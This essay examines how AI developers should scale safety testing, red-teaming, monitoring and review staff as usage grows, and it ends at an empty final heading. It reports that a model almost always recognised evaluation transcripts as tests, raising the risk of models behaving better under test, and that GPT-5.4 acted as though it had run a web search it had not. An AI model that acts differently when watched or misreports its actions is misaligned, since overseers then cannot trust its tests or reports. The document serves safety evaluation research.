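# How much safety evaluation and red-teaming capacity AI developers should commit as deployment grows

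## What safety testing capacity is, and what counts as deployment volume

AI developers use both people and software to test their models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before release and to keep checking them afterwards. Testing capacity is the staff hours, expertise, computing power ("compute"), model access and calendar time that a developer has for this work. Deployment volume is how much a system is used. Testing capacity does not automatically grow with deployment volume. Use grows as soon as a product attracts more users, while new testers must be hired, trained and given access to the unreleased model, so a company whose product's use doubles in a year can end that year with the same testing operation.

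Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged a version of this problem in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing. According to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), the company warned investors that its use of AI in its own research may push the capabilities of its models ahead of its ability to develop and validate safety measures. The warning concerns what models can do, but growth in their use also makes demands on many of the people who develop and validate those measures.

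### Four kinds of work

An evaluation is a structured test that measures what a model can do or how often it behaves in an undesired way. Like a driving test, it sets every candidate the same tasks and marks them by the same criteria. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a test by the industry and research group MLCommons. The test gives a model more than 43,000 fixed prompts covering 13 categories of harm, and a second model scores the answers.

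Red-teaming is a search, by people or models, for inputs and situations in which a system fails. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares it to a bank hiring a team to break into its own vault. The bank will equip the team for the kind of attack it fears, so the team can miss other weaknesses. A team given lockpicks and rope won't learn whether a smooth talker could fool a branch employee, and if it fails to open the vault, the bank may feel safer than it is.

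Ofcom classes red-teaming as a type of evaluation, but for planning it makes sense to count it separately from fixed tests. A fixed test can run unattended once written, while red-teaming needs someone to notice when an odd phrasing partly works and follow it up.

Monitoring means watching a product in live use, much as a bank's fraud software looks for card payments in countries the customer has never visited. Ofcom describes two simple forms for AI products: user reporting, where people flag harmful answers they receive, and spot checks, where staff read a random sample of live responses at regular intervals. This work has to continue after launch. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that it may discover some capabilities only after it has deployed a model, and may then have to withdraw or retrain it at significant expense (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its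 Test Subjects*, 2026).

Adjudication is the human decision on whether a flag is a real problem and what to do about it. A flag is any item that a monitor, a test or a user report marks for review. At the bank, an employee adjudicates by ringing the customer and then blocking the card or letting the payment through. Evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring all produce flags, so a shortage of adjudicators delays the other three.

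### Why capacity is more than headcount

The few staffing figures that developers had shared by 2024, collected by Ofcom, show that headcount is a poor measure of testing capacity. OpenAI invited 50 domain experts to red-team GPT-4 before release, and each spent 10 to 40 hours on it over six months, for about $100 an hour. That totals 500 to 2,000 hours, or at most about one full-time employee's year, though one employee would not have covered all their fields. At Meta, 350 people red-teamed Llama 2 and only about 20 of them belonged to the internal team, so a count of Meta's own staff would have missed over 90% of the testers.

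Compute can replace some of this labour. Ofcom cites research in which prompts written by a language model compared well with handwritten ones for diversity and complexity. It also cites OpenAI's finding that automated classifiers label content about as well as some lightly trained moderators, though experienced moderators do better than both. CSET later examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly. Over half of those 18 used AI to score the answers, none offered explicit infrastructure for human scoring, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the scores were. CSET also doubted that generative AI has the creativity that red-teaming requires. That doubt may be less justified for newer models. The lack of reliability data is a harder problem, because someone with the right knowledge has to check an automated scorer before its scores can replace a reviewer's.

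Extra compute can add to the human workload because long automated runs produce long logs. CSET warns that the quantity can overwhelm the people who have to interpret and act on them.

Testers' expertise is also specific to particular languages and cultures. Ofcom describes how ActiveFence, a company that tests models for safety, used native speakers to write or translate attacks in seven languages. Its Bengali hate-speech prompts used the phrasing of a particular strand of Bangladeshi nationalism. Adding testers who spoke only English would not have helped with those prompts. Expertise in AI may matter less than expected. When the social media company Snap paid outside hackers for each flaw they found in its image features, a member of its safety team was surprised that many of them knew little about AI and got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

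Lack of access can limit safety testing even when a developer has enough money and staff. Making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, so firms there cannot directly red-team a model for it.

Calendar time is the least flexible part of testing capacity. Google's red-team exercises typically last one and a half to three months. More people can test more in that period, but some steps have to happen in order. Testers adjust their attacks to what they have just seen, engineers retrain the model or add a filter, and then somebody should test the repaired version. Testing adds little safety without the repair, which experts told Ofcom some firms skip in their eagerness to deploy.

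### Candidate measures of volume

Weekly users are the most familiar measure of deployment volume, but companies' user figures are not directly comparable. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026), a Polish news report, notes that Google and Meta give monthly figures for their assistants while OpenAI gives a weekly one. Someone who opens an app once a month counts in every monthly total but in only about one in four weekly totals. The figures also differ in which products they cover. The billion "active users" that OpenAI announced in July 2026 included users of its coding product and workplace platform as well as ChatGPT, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

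The number of messages reflects what the model does more closely than the number of users. OpenAI said in the July announcement that people use its technology "more deeply" as they gain confidence in it, which a user count does not measure. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reported that in August the company lifted the limits on standard text conversations for free accounts. The number of messages can therefore grow without any new users.

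Agent runs, in which an AI system carries out a task over many steps, are a third candidate for measuring deployment volume. Message counts don't capture this activity. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, are always on and act without a prompt. Each has its own cloud computer for browsing and, with the user's permission, can sign in to accounts and make purchases, though the user must confirm every payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that a user who sent ten messages a day switches to an agent that takes 200 actions a day without being prompted. The user count stays at one, messages fall to zero, and the number of chances for something to go wrong rises twentyfold.

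None of these measures includes the agents a developer runs for its own work. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures measure output, not the number of agents at work. To include internal agents in its measure of volume, a developer would have to count their runs from its own logs.

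Revenue is a poor proxy for deployment volume because it depends on price as well as use, though investors demand it and companies report it. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay per token, a small unit of the text a model processes, and the rest from subscriptions. After OpenAI cut the price of its model Luna by 80% in July 2026, a fivefold rise in the tokens customers bought would have left revenue from the model unchanged.

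The risk per dollar of revenue also varies. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. Those customers probably create far more work for reviewers per dollar than other customers do.

Anthropic and OpenAI compare very differently by revenue and by number of people served. Mediasat reports about 40 million customers and $17 billion in revenue for Anthropic in the latest quarter, and more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and $10 billion a quarter for OpenAI. Anthropic therefore has 1.7 times OpenAI's revenue, while OpenAI serves about 30 times as many people, though the second comparison is rough because a "customer" and a "weekly user" are different things. Anthropic would have the larger safety team if staffing were proportional to revenue, but a team about one-thirtieth the size of OpenAI's if it were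 proportional to people served.

Neither rule is right for every harm. Bad medical advice to teenagers is likely to grow with the number of conversations, while damage by coding agents is likely to grow with the number of agent runs. It seems better to tie each kind of testing to the measure that the harm grows with than to look for one number for all use.

### How fast volume has grown

Two public series give a sense of the range. The first is ChatGPT's weekly users. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the figures OpenAI has disclosed since 2023, including 500 million at the end of March 2025 and 1.2 billion in September–October 2026.

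The second is Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to pay-per-use customers by 13 and adds monthly subscriptions times 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by Willison (2026). A pay-per-use customer who spends an extra $1 million in one busy month thus adds $13 million to the run rate. The run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic cautions that the run rate is neither revenue under standard accounting rules nor a forecast, and that no outside party has verified the underlying data.

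The doubling time follows from two points in a series:

doubling time = months elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(end value ÷ start value)

For ChatGPT, the doubling time is 18 × 0.693 ÷ ln 2.4, or about 14 months. All the doubling times below are calculated this way; neither company reported them.

| Series | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users | 500 million, end of March 2025 | 1.2 billion, September 2026 | about 14 months |
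| ChatGPT weekly users, last year only | 800 million, October 2025 | 1.2 billion, September–October 2026 | about 20 months |
| Anthropic run rate | $9 billion, end of 2025 | $81 billion, end of October 2026 | about 3.2 months |
| Anthropic run rate, last month only | $71 billion, end of September 2026 | $81 billion, end of October 2026 | about 5 months |

The $71 billion figure comes from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew from $9 billion to $71 billion in the first nine months of 2026, doubling about every 3.0 months. At October's pace, it would double about every 5 months.

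Both series have slowed, and the estimates depend heavily on the end points chosen. OpenAI still gave "more than 1.2 billion" for ChatGPT in December 2026, which lengthens the 14-month estimate to 16 months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, likewise reported slower growth at Anthropic even as quarterly revenue reached $17 billion. Companies also misjudge their own growth. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had first projected, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). The estimates of 14 months and 3.2 months are reasonable slow and fast cases for planning, but they are a bad basis for extrapolating several years ahead. The 3.2-month estimate also reflects any changes in Anthropic's prices and product mix.

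The gap between the two cases matters because testing takes time. During a three-month red-team exercise, use grows by about 16% in the slow case. In the fast case, it nearly doubles by the time the team reports (a calculation that assumes use tracks revenue).

### The exact question

A usable commitment to safety testing capacity must specify what the developer promises, the unit it is measured in, the measure of deployment volume it is tied to, and the consequence of missing it. Without these details, the question of how much capacity a developer should commit is too loose to have an answer that anyone could check.

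Most simple pledges leave at least one of these open. A promise to keep safety staff at a fixed share of the workforce uses people as its unit, but its measure is company size. Agent runs could grow tenfold without any hiring, and the developer would still be keeping its promise. A spending pledge is hard for outsiders to verify. Ofcom found in 2024 that no firm disclosed the full cost of a red-team exercise.

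A complete commitment might read as follows, with invented numbers: "For each doubling of weekly agent runs, the developer will add 400 hours a week of adjudication by reviewers who know the relevant field. It will do so within ten weeks, and will admit no new customers to the agent product until it has." Without the bar on new customers, the developer could miss the target without consequence. If the commitment were tied to revenue instead of agent runs, a price cut could cancel the hiring while use kept growing.

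## How failures multiply with use, and how much testing reveals them

A model that misbehaves in one message out of a million will misbehave about once a day if people send it a million messages a day. At two million messages it will do so about twice a day, though nobody has changed the model. The expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the volume:

expected failures = p × n

Here p is the chance that one message leads to a failure and n is the number of messages. For harms where a single case is too many, a developer also needs the chance of at least one. One message passes without a failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent messages all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so

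chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million messages is 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example in a footnote and treats this chance as roughly equal to the expected number of failures. That works when the expected number is small, so 0.01 expected failures means a 1% chance of at least one. As the expected number rises, the chance falls further below it, because an average of one failure a day includes some days with two or three failures and others with none. At three expected failures, the chance of at least one is 95%. Beyond that, more use hardly changes the chance but keeps raising the expected number.

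Only the second formula requires failures to be independent. If a thousand people copy the same trick from a forum on one afternoon, the yearly average may be unchanged, but the failures happen close together.

### Small shares of a very large number

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. If the shares have held, the 1.2 billion weekly users of autumn 2026 would include about 840,000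 people in the first group and 1.8 million in the second.

These numbers are rough, and OpenAI warned that they may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when events are this rare. Counted by message instead of by user, the share for psychosis or mania is 0.01%. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 1,000 would produce about ten false cases for every real one. Even the clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

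The estimates also count people in distress, most of whom the model may have answered well. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, is a better source on failures of the model itself. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used automated graders on a sample of ChatGPT conversations from March 2026. They found that GPT-5.4 mirrored, reinforced or escalated delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 responses, and gave unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide in 3.7. Over a billion responses, those rates would produce 52,000 and 37,000 failures, though these totals are only indicative because the sample left out business customers and several other kinds of traffic. A billion responses is a realistic volume, since Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day.

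A developer can hold the number of failures steady only by cutting the failure rate as fast as volume grows. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory responses in conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65%. At 35% of the old rate, the number of failures returns to its old level once volume has grown 2.9-fold, or about one and a half doublings. That takes 21 months at ChatGPT's doubling time of 14 months, and less than five months in the fast case, where use doubles every 3.2 months.

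### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer runs m tests and sees no failure. The true rate could still be above zero, and the question is how far above. A model with failure rate p passes all m tests with probability (1 − p)^m. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

(1 − p)^m = 0.05

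Taking logarithms gives m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ m

Under the "rule of three", a developer that runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. At that upper limit, a billion messages would contain about 300,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, but the developer can't tell from these tests alone.

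The rule also gives the number of tests needed for a chosen ceiling. To be 95% confident of at most k expected failures in n messages, a developer must run 3n ÷ k tests without a failure. For a billion messages, limiting expected failures to one takes 3 billion such tests, and limiting the chance of any failure to 1% takes 300 billion. If a single test fails, the bound no longer holds, and the developer must repair the model and start counting again.

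Measuring a failure rate takes more test runs than showing that it is at or below a given level. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that fails once in 100,000 tries. Estimating that rate with a standard error of one in a million, or a tenth of the rate, takes about 10 million runs. By the rule of three, 300,000 runs without a failure would show that the rate was no higher than one in 100,000.

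This arithmetic assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users will do, but most tests aren't. Developers often choose prompts for their difficulty, so the failure rate in testing overstates the rate in use. OpenAI cautions that its error rates on challenging mental-health conversations do not represent average traffic. Tests can also understate the failure rate, which is more dangerous. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use, and it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, against 5.4% of those from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it could pass 10,000 tests and still fail in use at a rate far above 3 in 10,000.

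### Forecasting failures from near misses

A pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful answer. Two prompts may both get a refusal, although one would produce a harmful answer once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, uses that difference to predict failures that have not yet occurred. It relies on the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed query, sampled once, produces the undesired behaviour.

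1. Collect between 100 and 1,000 queries of the kind that worries the developer, such as attempts to obtain instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p, so the order of the queries stays the same.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the fraction of queries that scored at least as high. In a set of 1,000, the top query stands for 1 in 1,000 and the tenth for 1 in 100.
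5. Plot the logarithm of that fraction against the score and fit a straight line through the ten points by least squares. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for floods and other record events, gives reason to expect a line here for many distributions.
6. Extend the line to the size of the deployment and read off the score of the worst query expected there, then convert it back into a probability.

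The values read off the line are extreme quantiles, the levels that only 1 query in n exceeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the 1-in-1,000 query has one of 10^−4. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here by a third. The 1-in-10,000 query should then have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, and the 1-in-100,000 query about 10^−1.8, or 1 in 60. If the developer had sampled one response to each of the 1,000 test queries, almost certainly none would have shown the failure.

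Jones and colleagues tested this on 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each, they had a model write 100,000 queries, used a small part as the test set, and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the straight-line method with a simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and estimates the extremes from its tail. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of roughly 50) for the straight-line method and 2.4 (a factor of roughly 250) for the baseline.

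The average error was a factor of 50, but 72% of the straight-line forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The direction of the errors is more reassuring, because the straight-line method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate is the worse mistake because it gives the developer a false sense of security.

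The method was better at forecasting how often queries that routinely elicit the behaviour would appear. Its forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the baseline was off by a factor of 2,000 or more. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one bad output when every query gets a single response. That chance could be high even when no individual query was especially dangerous, because thousands of small probabilities add up.

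The forecasts can also help a developer allocate a red-teaming budget. Jones and colleagues compared two automated red-teamers, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that wrote better attacks but used 10 to 100 times as much compute per query, to see which would find the single most effective attack for a fixed amount of compute. Choosing by forecast identified the better red-teamer in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the one that won more often. When the two red-teamers' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based choice was correct 79% of the time. The overall gain is modest, but it comes mostly from settings where the choice makes a large difference.

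Forecasting 90,000 queries from 1,000 saves less testing than it appears to. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one exact sentence, which they could calculate in a single pass through the model, and didn't count other wordings of the same instructions. To check for useful instructions in any wording, they had to sample Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 times per query, and sometimes 500. At 100 samples each, testing 1,000 queries takes 100,000 outputs, more than running all 90,000 deployment queries once. The forecasts still worked well in that experiment, so the method could be useful for deployments far larger than the test.

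No one has checked these forecasts at a billion queries. The longest ones reached about 1,000 times the size of the test set, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion means a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues argue that this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic for a line fitted to ten points, which they admit is sensitive to the particular queries in the test set. The models were also all from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families of 2024, and newer models may have tails of a different shape.

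### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried a more direct way to estimate how often users will encounter failures. In June 2026 it described Deployment Simulation, in which the developer takes a random sample of recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next response. Automated graders then count the undesired behaviours, and the share of bad responses serves as the forecast. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

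In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 series models, dated August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it forecast the rates of 20 undesired behaviours, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The median error across the models was a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Errors in the tail were roughly ten times larger.

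The largest error for GPT-5.4 was worse than that, and it underestimated how often the model would engage in "calculator hacking", which means using its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues report a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and an actual rate of 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Over a billion responses, a developer would have expected 17,000 cases and seen 352,000. This failure does little harm, but the next large underestimate could involve a more harmful one.

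Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did and requires no new tests. Over all 20 behaviours, they found no evidence that simulation was more accurate. It did better on the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, with a smaller error for 8 of 11. Developers most need warning about these behaviours, but nobody knows beforehand which they are. The researchers also revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

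OpenAI puts the detection floor, the lowest failure rate the test can be expected to reveal, at 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that rate could cause nearly 5,000 failures in a billion messages without the simulation detecting it. The test could also miss more frequent failures. At a rate of exactly 1 in 200,000, a sample of 200,000 conversations contains one failure on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. By the rule of three, if a sample of that size contains no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 15,000 failures in a billion messages, at 95% confidence.

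New kinds of failure must occur more often than known kinds before testing reliably detects them, because graders count only what someone has told them to look for. Williams and colleagues estimated that their audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations would reliably surface an unknown type only if it occurred more than about once in 35,000 responses, assuming the audit catches any type that appears at least ten times. The table compares these detection limits. The failure counts and the rows based on the rule of three are calculations, not reported results.

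| Test | Highest rate that could escape it | Failures in a billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clean tests | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Audit for new failure types, 700,000 conversations | about 1 in 35,000 | about 29,000 |
| 200,000 clean replays, rule of three | about 1 in 67,000 | 15,000 |
| Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's stated floor | 1 in 200,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 billion clean tests | 1 in a billion | 1 |

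Agents' work is harder to replay than chat. An agent's next step depends on files and websites that have since changed, and an unreleased model running on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original conversation, the matching code and a record of past tool responses. When a GPT-5.4 judge was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. They used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI staff. Even if none had contained a failure, by the rule of three the true rate could still have been as high as one in 40,000 runs, and a single run can involve hundreds of actions.

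### Sampling where failures are likely

Random sampling wastes most of the testing effort on cases that never go wrong. Three papers from 2026 describe different ways to reduce this waste, and the probabilities they estimate are easy to confuse with one another.

Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a single query. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model is to give it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 50 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one-fiftieth. This method, called importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. It requires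 access to the model's weights, which developers have and most outside testers don't.

The same experiments show that rewording a question can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Microsoft's model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. After another model reworded the question, with no attempt to trick Phi-4, the chance was 19%. A low probability for one wording is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate across a population of users.

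Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to the inputs. They took school maths problems with slots for names and numbers, and found that each model's mistakes clustered around a few values. For one open model from OpenAI, about 82% of the failures on one problem involved the fraction 2/7. Their procedure learns which inputs tend to cause failures, samples those more often, and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. In the best case it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling, though in another set-up the reduction was less than fourfold. It is uncertain how well this carries over to safety testing, because conversations lack the clear right answers and fixed slots of maths problems.

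In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages, a technique engineers call subset simulation. They tested for runaway responses, which waste computing power. One test estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce a response longer than 20,000 tokens. They sent it 1,000 artificial prompts and kept the tenth that drew the longest responses, all above 878 tokens. They then varied those prompts, discarded variants whose responses fell below that length, and again kept the top tenth, now above 1,719 tokens. Another round raised the threshold to 8,118 tokens. About a third of the responses in the final group exceeded 20,000 tokens. Multiplying the fractions from each stage, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, gives an estimated probability of about 3 in 10,000. The test took 3,700 evaluations;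 the same number of random samples would have produced about one such response.

Each further stage takes 900 evaluations and makes the reachable event ten times rarer, whereas random sampling needs ten times as many tests for the same step. In theory, about 8,200 evaluations would reach a one-in-a-billion event, but Eshra and colleagues checked their estimates against random sampling in only four configurations and don't claim they are accurate for much rarer events. The technique also needs a severity score with intermediate steps. Response length has them, but there are few when a model either refuses to help with a weapon or gives a full answer.

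| Work | What the probability refers to | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | a bad output from the most dangerous of n similar queries | Claude 3 and 3.5 |
| Williams and colleagues | misbehaviour in the next response of a recent real conversation | GPT-5 series |
| Angell and colleagues | a harmful answer to one fixed query | small open models |
| Kim and colleagues | a wrong answer to a random variant of a maths problem | two open models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
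| Eshra and colleagues | a response past a severity threshold, for random artificial prompts | ten open models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Only the rate from replayed conversations in the table can sensibly be multiplied by a number of messages to predict failures in use. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment, and swapping the small model that generates their prompts changed some results by up to a factor of 100.

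### Which testing has to grow with use

Whether testing must grow with use depends on whether the developer wants to limit the rate of failures or their total number. Limiting the rate takes a fixed number of tests, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. Showing that a behaviour occurs in no more than one message in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests in which it never appears, whether users send a million messages a week or a billion.

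If a developer instead limits the number of failures, the number of randomly sampled tests has to grow in proportion to use. With a limit of 1,000 failures a week, a developer handling 100 million messages a week needs 300,000 tests without a failure, and one handling a billion needs 3 million.

Better sampling reduces the need for more testing as use grows, but mostly just delays it. A 20-fold saving offsets 4.3 doublings of volume, which take five years if volume doubles every 14 months, or 14 months if it doubles every 3.2 months. Only the forecasts of Jones and colleagues and the staged method of Eshra and colleagues could remove the need for test sets to grow in step with volume. Both remain unproven at the scale where they would matter most, so a developer that relies on them should still enlarge its test sets as use grows, to limit how far it has to extrapolate.

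How much monitoring has to grow with use also depends on its purpose. A random sample of live conversations, fixed in size, is enough to estimate how often something goes wrong. A monitor meant to catch and stop every failure has to check every message, so its compute grows in proportion to use. The number of flags for people to review grows at the same rate, unless the failure rate or the share of false alarms falls.

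The amount of testing needed to find out what new models can do depends on how often the developer releases them and how capable they are. A tenfold rise in messages to the same model is no reason to repeat these tests ten times.

#### Attackers who adapt

The arithmetic treats failures as randomly spread over messages, but attackers choose what they send. Someone who finds a query with a 1% elicitation probability has a 95% chance of at least one success if they send it 300 times. Angell and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests with no tricks in them. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely response, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it was sampled 10,000 times per request. Llama-3.1-8B is a small, older model, but the formula applies to any model whose elicitation probabilities are above zero.

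A successful attack can also spread if the attacker publishes the query, and the failure rate then jumps even though total volume has barely moved. Testing against attackers should therefore depend on how many people have a reason to attack, how persistent they are and how quickly they share methods. Volume is a weak guide to any of these. A product with a few thousand customers and access to bank accounts may need more of this testing than a chatbot with millions of users. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adjust their queries to the model, so their forecasts don't establish how much of this testing is enough.

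#### Use that changes

A fixed sample of conversations is adequate only while it resembles current use. When a product's weekly users double, at least half of them were not using it at the start, and the old conversations may represent them poorly. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with conversations that volunteers had donated in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent data. For many behaviours, the rate also varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next.

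When Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error for GPT-5.4, they found that most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and the real environment. With a perfect simulation, changes in users' conversations would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold. They caution that this result does not cover a sudden jump in what models can do, such as a new tool. A developer can thus keep its sample the same size but should redraw it often and add separate samples for new products, languages and groups of customers. The work this takes depends more on how varied the use is than on how much of it there is.

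#### Failures of unequal severity

Counting failures gives a clumsy answer the same weight as a death. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one failure occurs once in 10,000 messages and does one unit of harm, while another occurs once in 10 million and does 100,000 units. Over a billion messages, the common failure does 100,000 units of harm and the rare one does 10 million. A simulation of a million messages would record about 100 cases of the common failure and has a 90% chance of containing none of the rare one. A developer that tested only in proportion to frequency would devote nearly all its effort to the common failure, which causes about 1% of the harm.

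OpenAI accepts this limit and says that red-teaming and targeted analysis remain necessary for failures of that kind. More random tests wouldn't replace them. Three million tests without a failure would leave room for 1,000 failures in a billion messages, and even 30 million would leave room for 100 cases of the rare failure. For harms this severe, a developer learns more by investigating whether the model can cause them and under what conditions. How much investigation this takes depends on the model and the harm rather than on how many people use the product.

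## From workload to staff numbers

Only part of a developer's safety testing has to grow with use, so staff numbers shouldn't rise in proportion to user numbers. A better method is to estimate the hours of work created by the workload drivers, the quantities whose growth creates safety work, and convert those hours into staff numbers.

### Four drivers

Each new model needs capability tests, a red-team campaign and perhaps a replay of past conversations, however many people use it. A new feature, language or tool creates work even when the model stays the same. If a chatbot gains the ability to read email, for example, testers have to find out whether a stranger can hijack it by sending a message. As people use the model, they generate flags and abuse reports that staff must review and decide on. The developer's training runs and the agents it runs for its own work also produce alerts, and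 their number can't be predicted from the number of customers.

The hours for a year are the sum of the four:

H = rR + fF + uU + iI

R is the number of releases, F the number of new features, languages and tools, U the number of flags raised during use, and I the number of internal agent projects and training runs. The lowercase letters are the staff hours needed for one of each. The number of staff is H divided by the hours one person can give to this work in a year, here 1,600. All the figures in the table are invented.

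| Driver | Number a year | Time for each | Hours, base year | Hours if users double | Hours if releases double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 4 | 3,000 hours | 12,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| New features, languages, tools | 10 | 600 hours | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Flags from use | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Internal projects and runs | 20 | 100 hours | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
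| Total | | | 40,000 | 60,000 | 52,000 |
| Staff needed | | | 25 | 37.5 | 32.5 |

If users and flags both double, the work grows by half. A developer that hired in proportion to users would have 50 people, about 12 too many. If releases double and users don't, the same developer would hire nobody and be seven or eight people short. The first case calls for more adjudicators and the second mostly for more red-teamers, so a surplus in one group won't necessarily cover a shortage in the other.

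A simple sum can underestimate the work when drivers multiply each other. If testers repeat 50 hours of checks in every language for every release, four releases in ten languages take 2,000 hours, and eight releases in twenty languages take 8,000. The hours per item, u, can also change. A reviewer may need ten minutes to judge a flagged chat and an hour to judge an agent run with hundreds of actions, so a shift from chats to agent runs could raise u sixfold even if the number of flags stayed the same.

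### Harm before release

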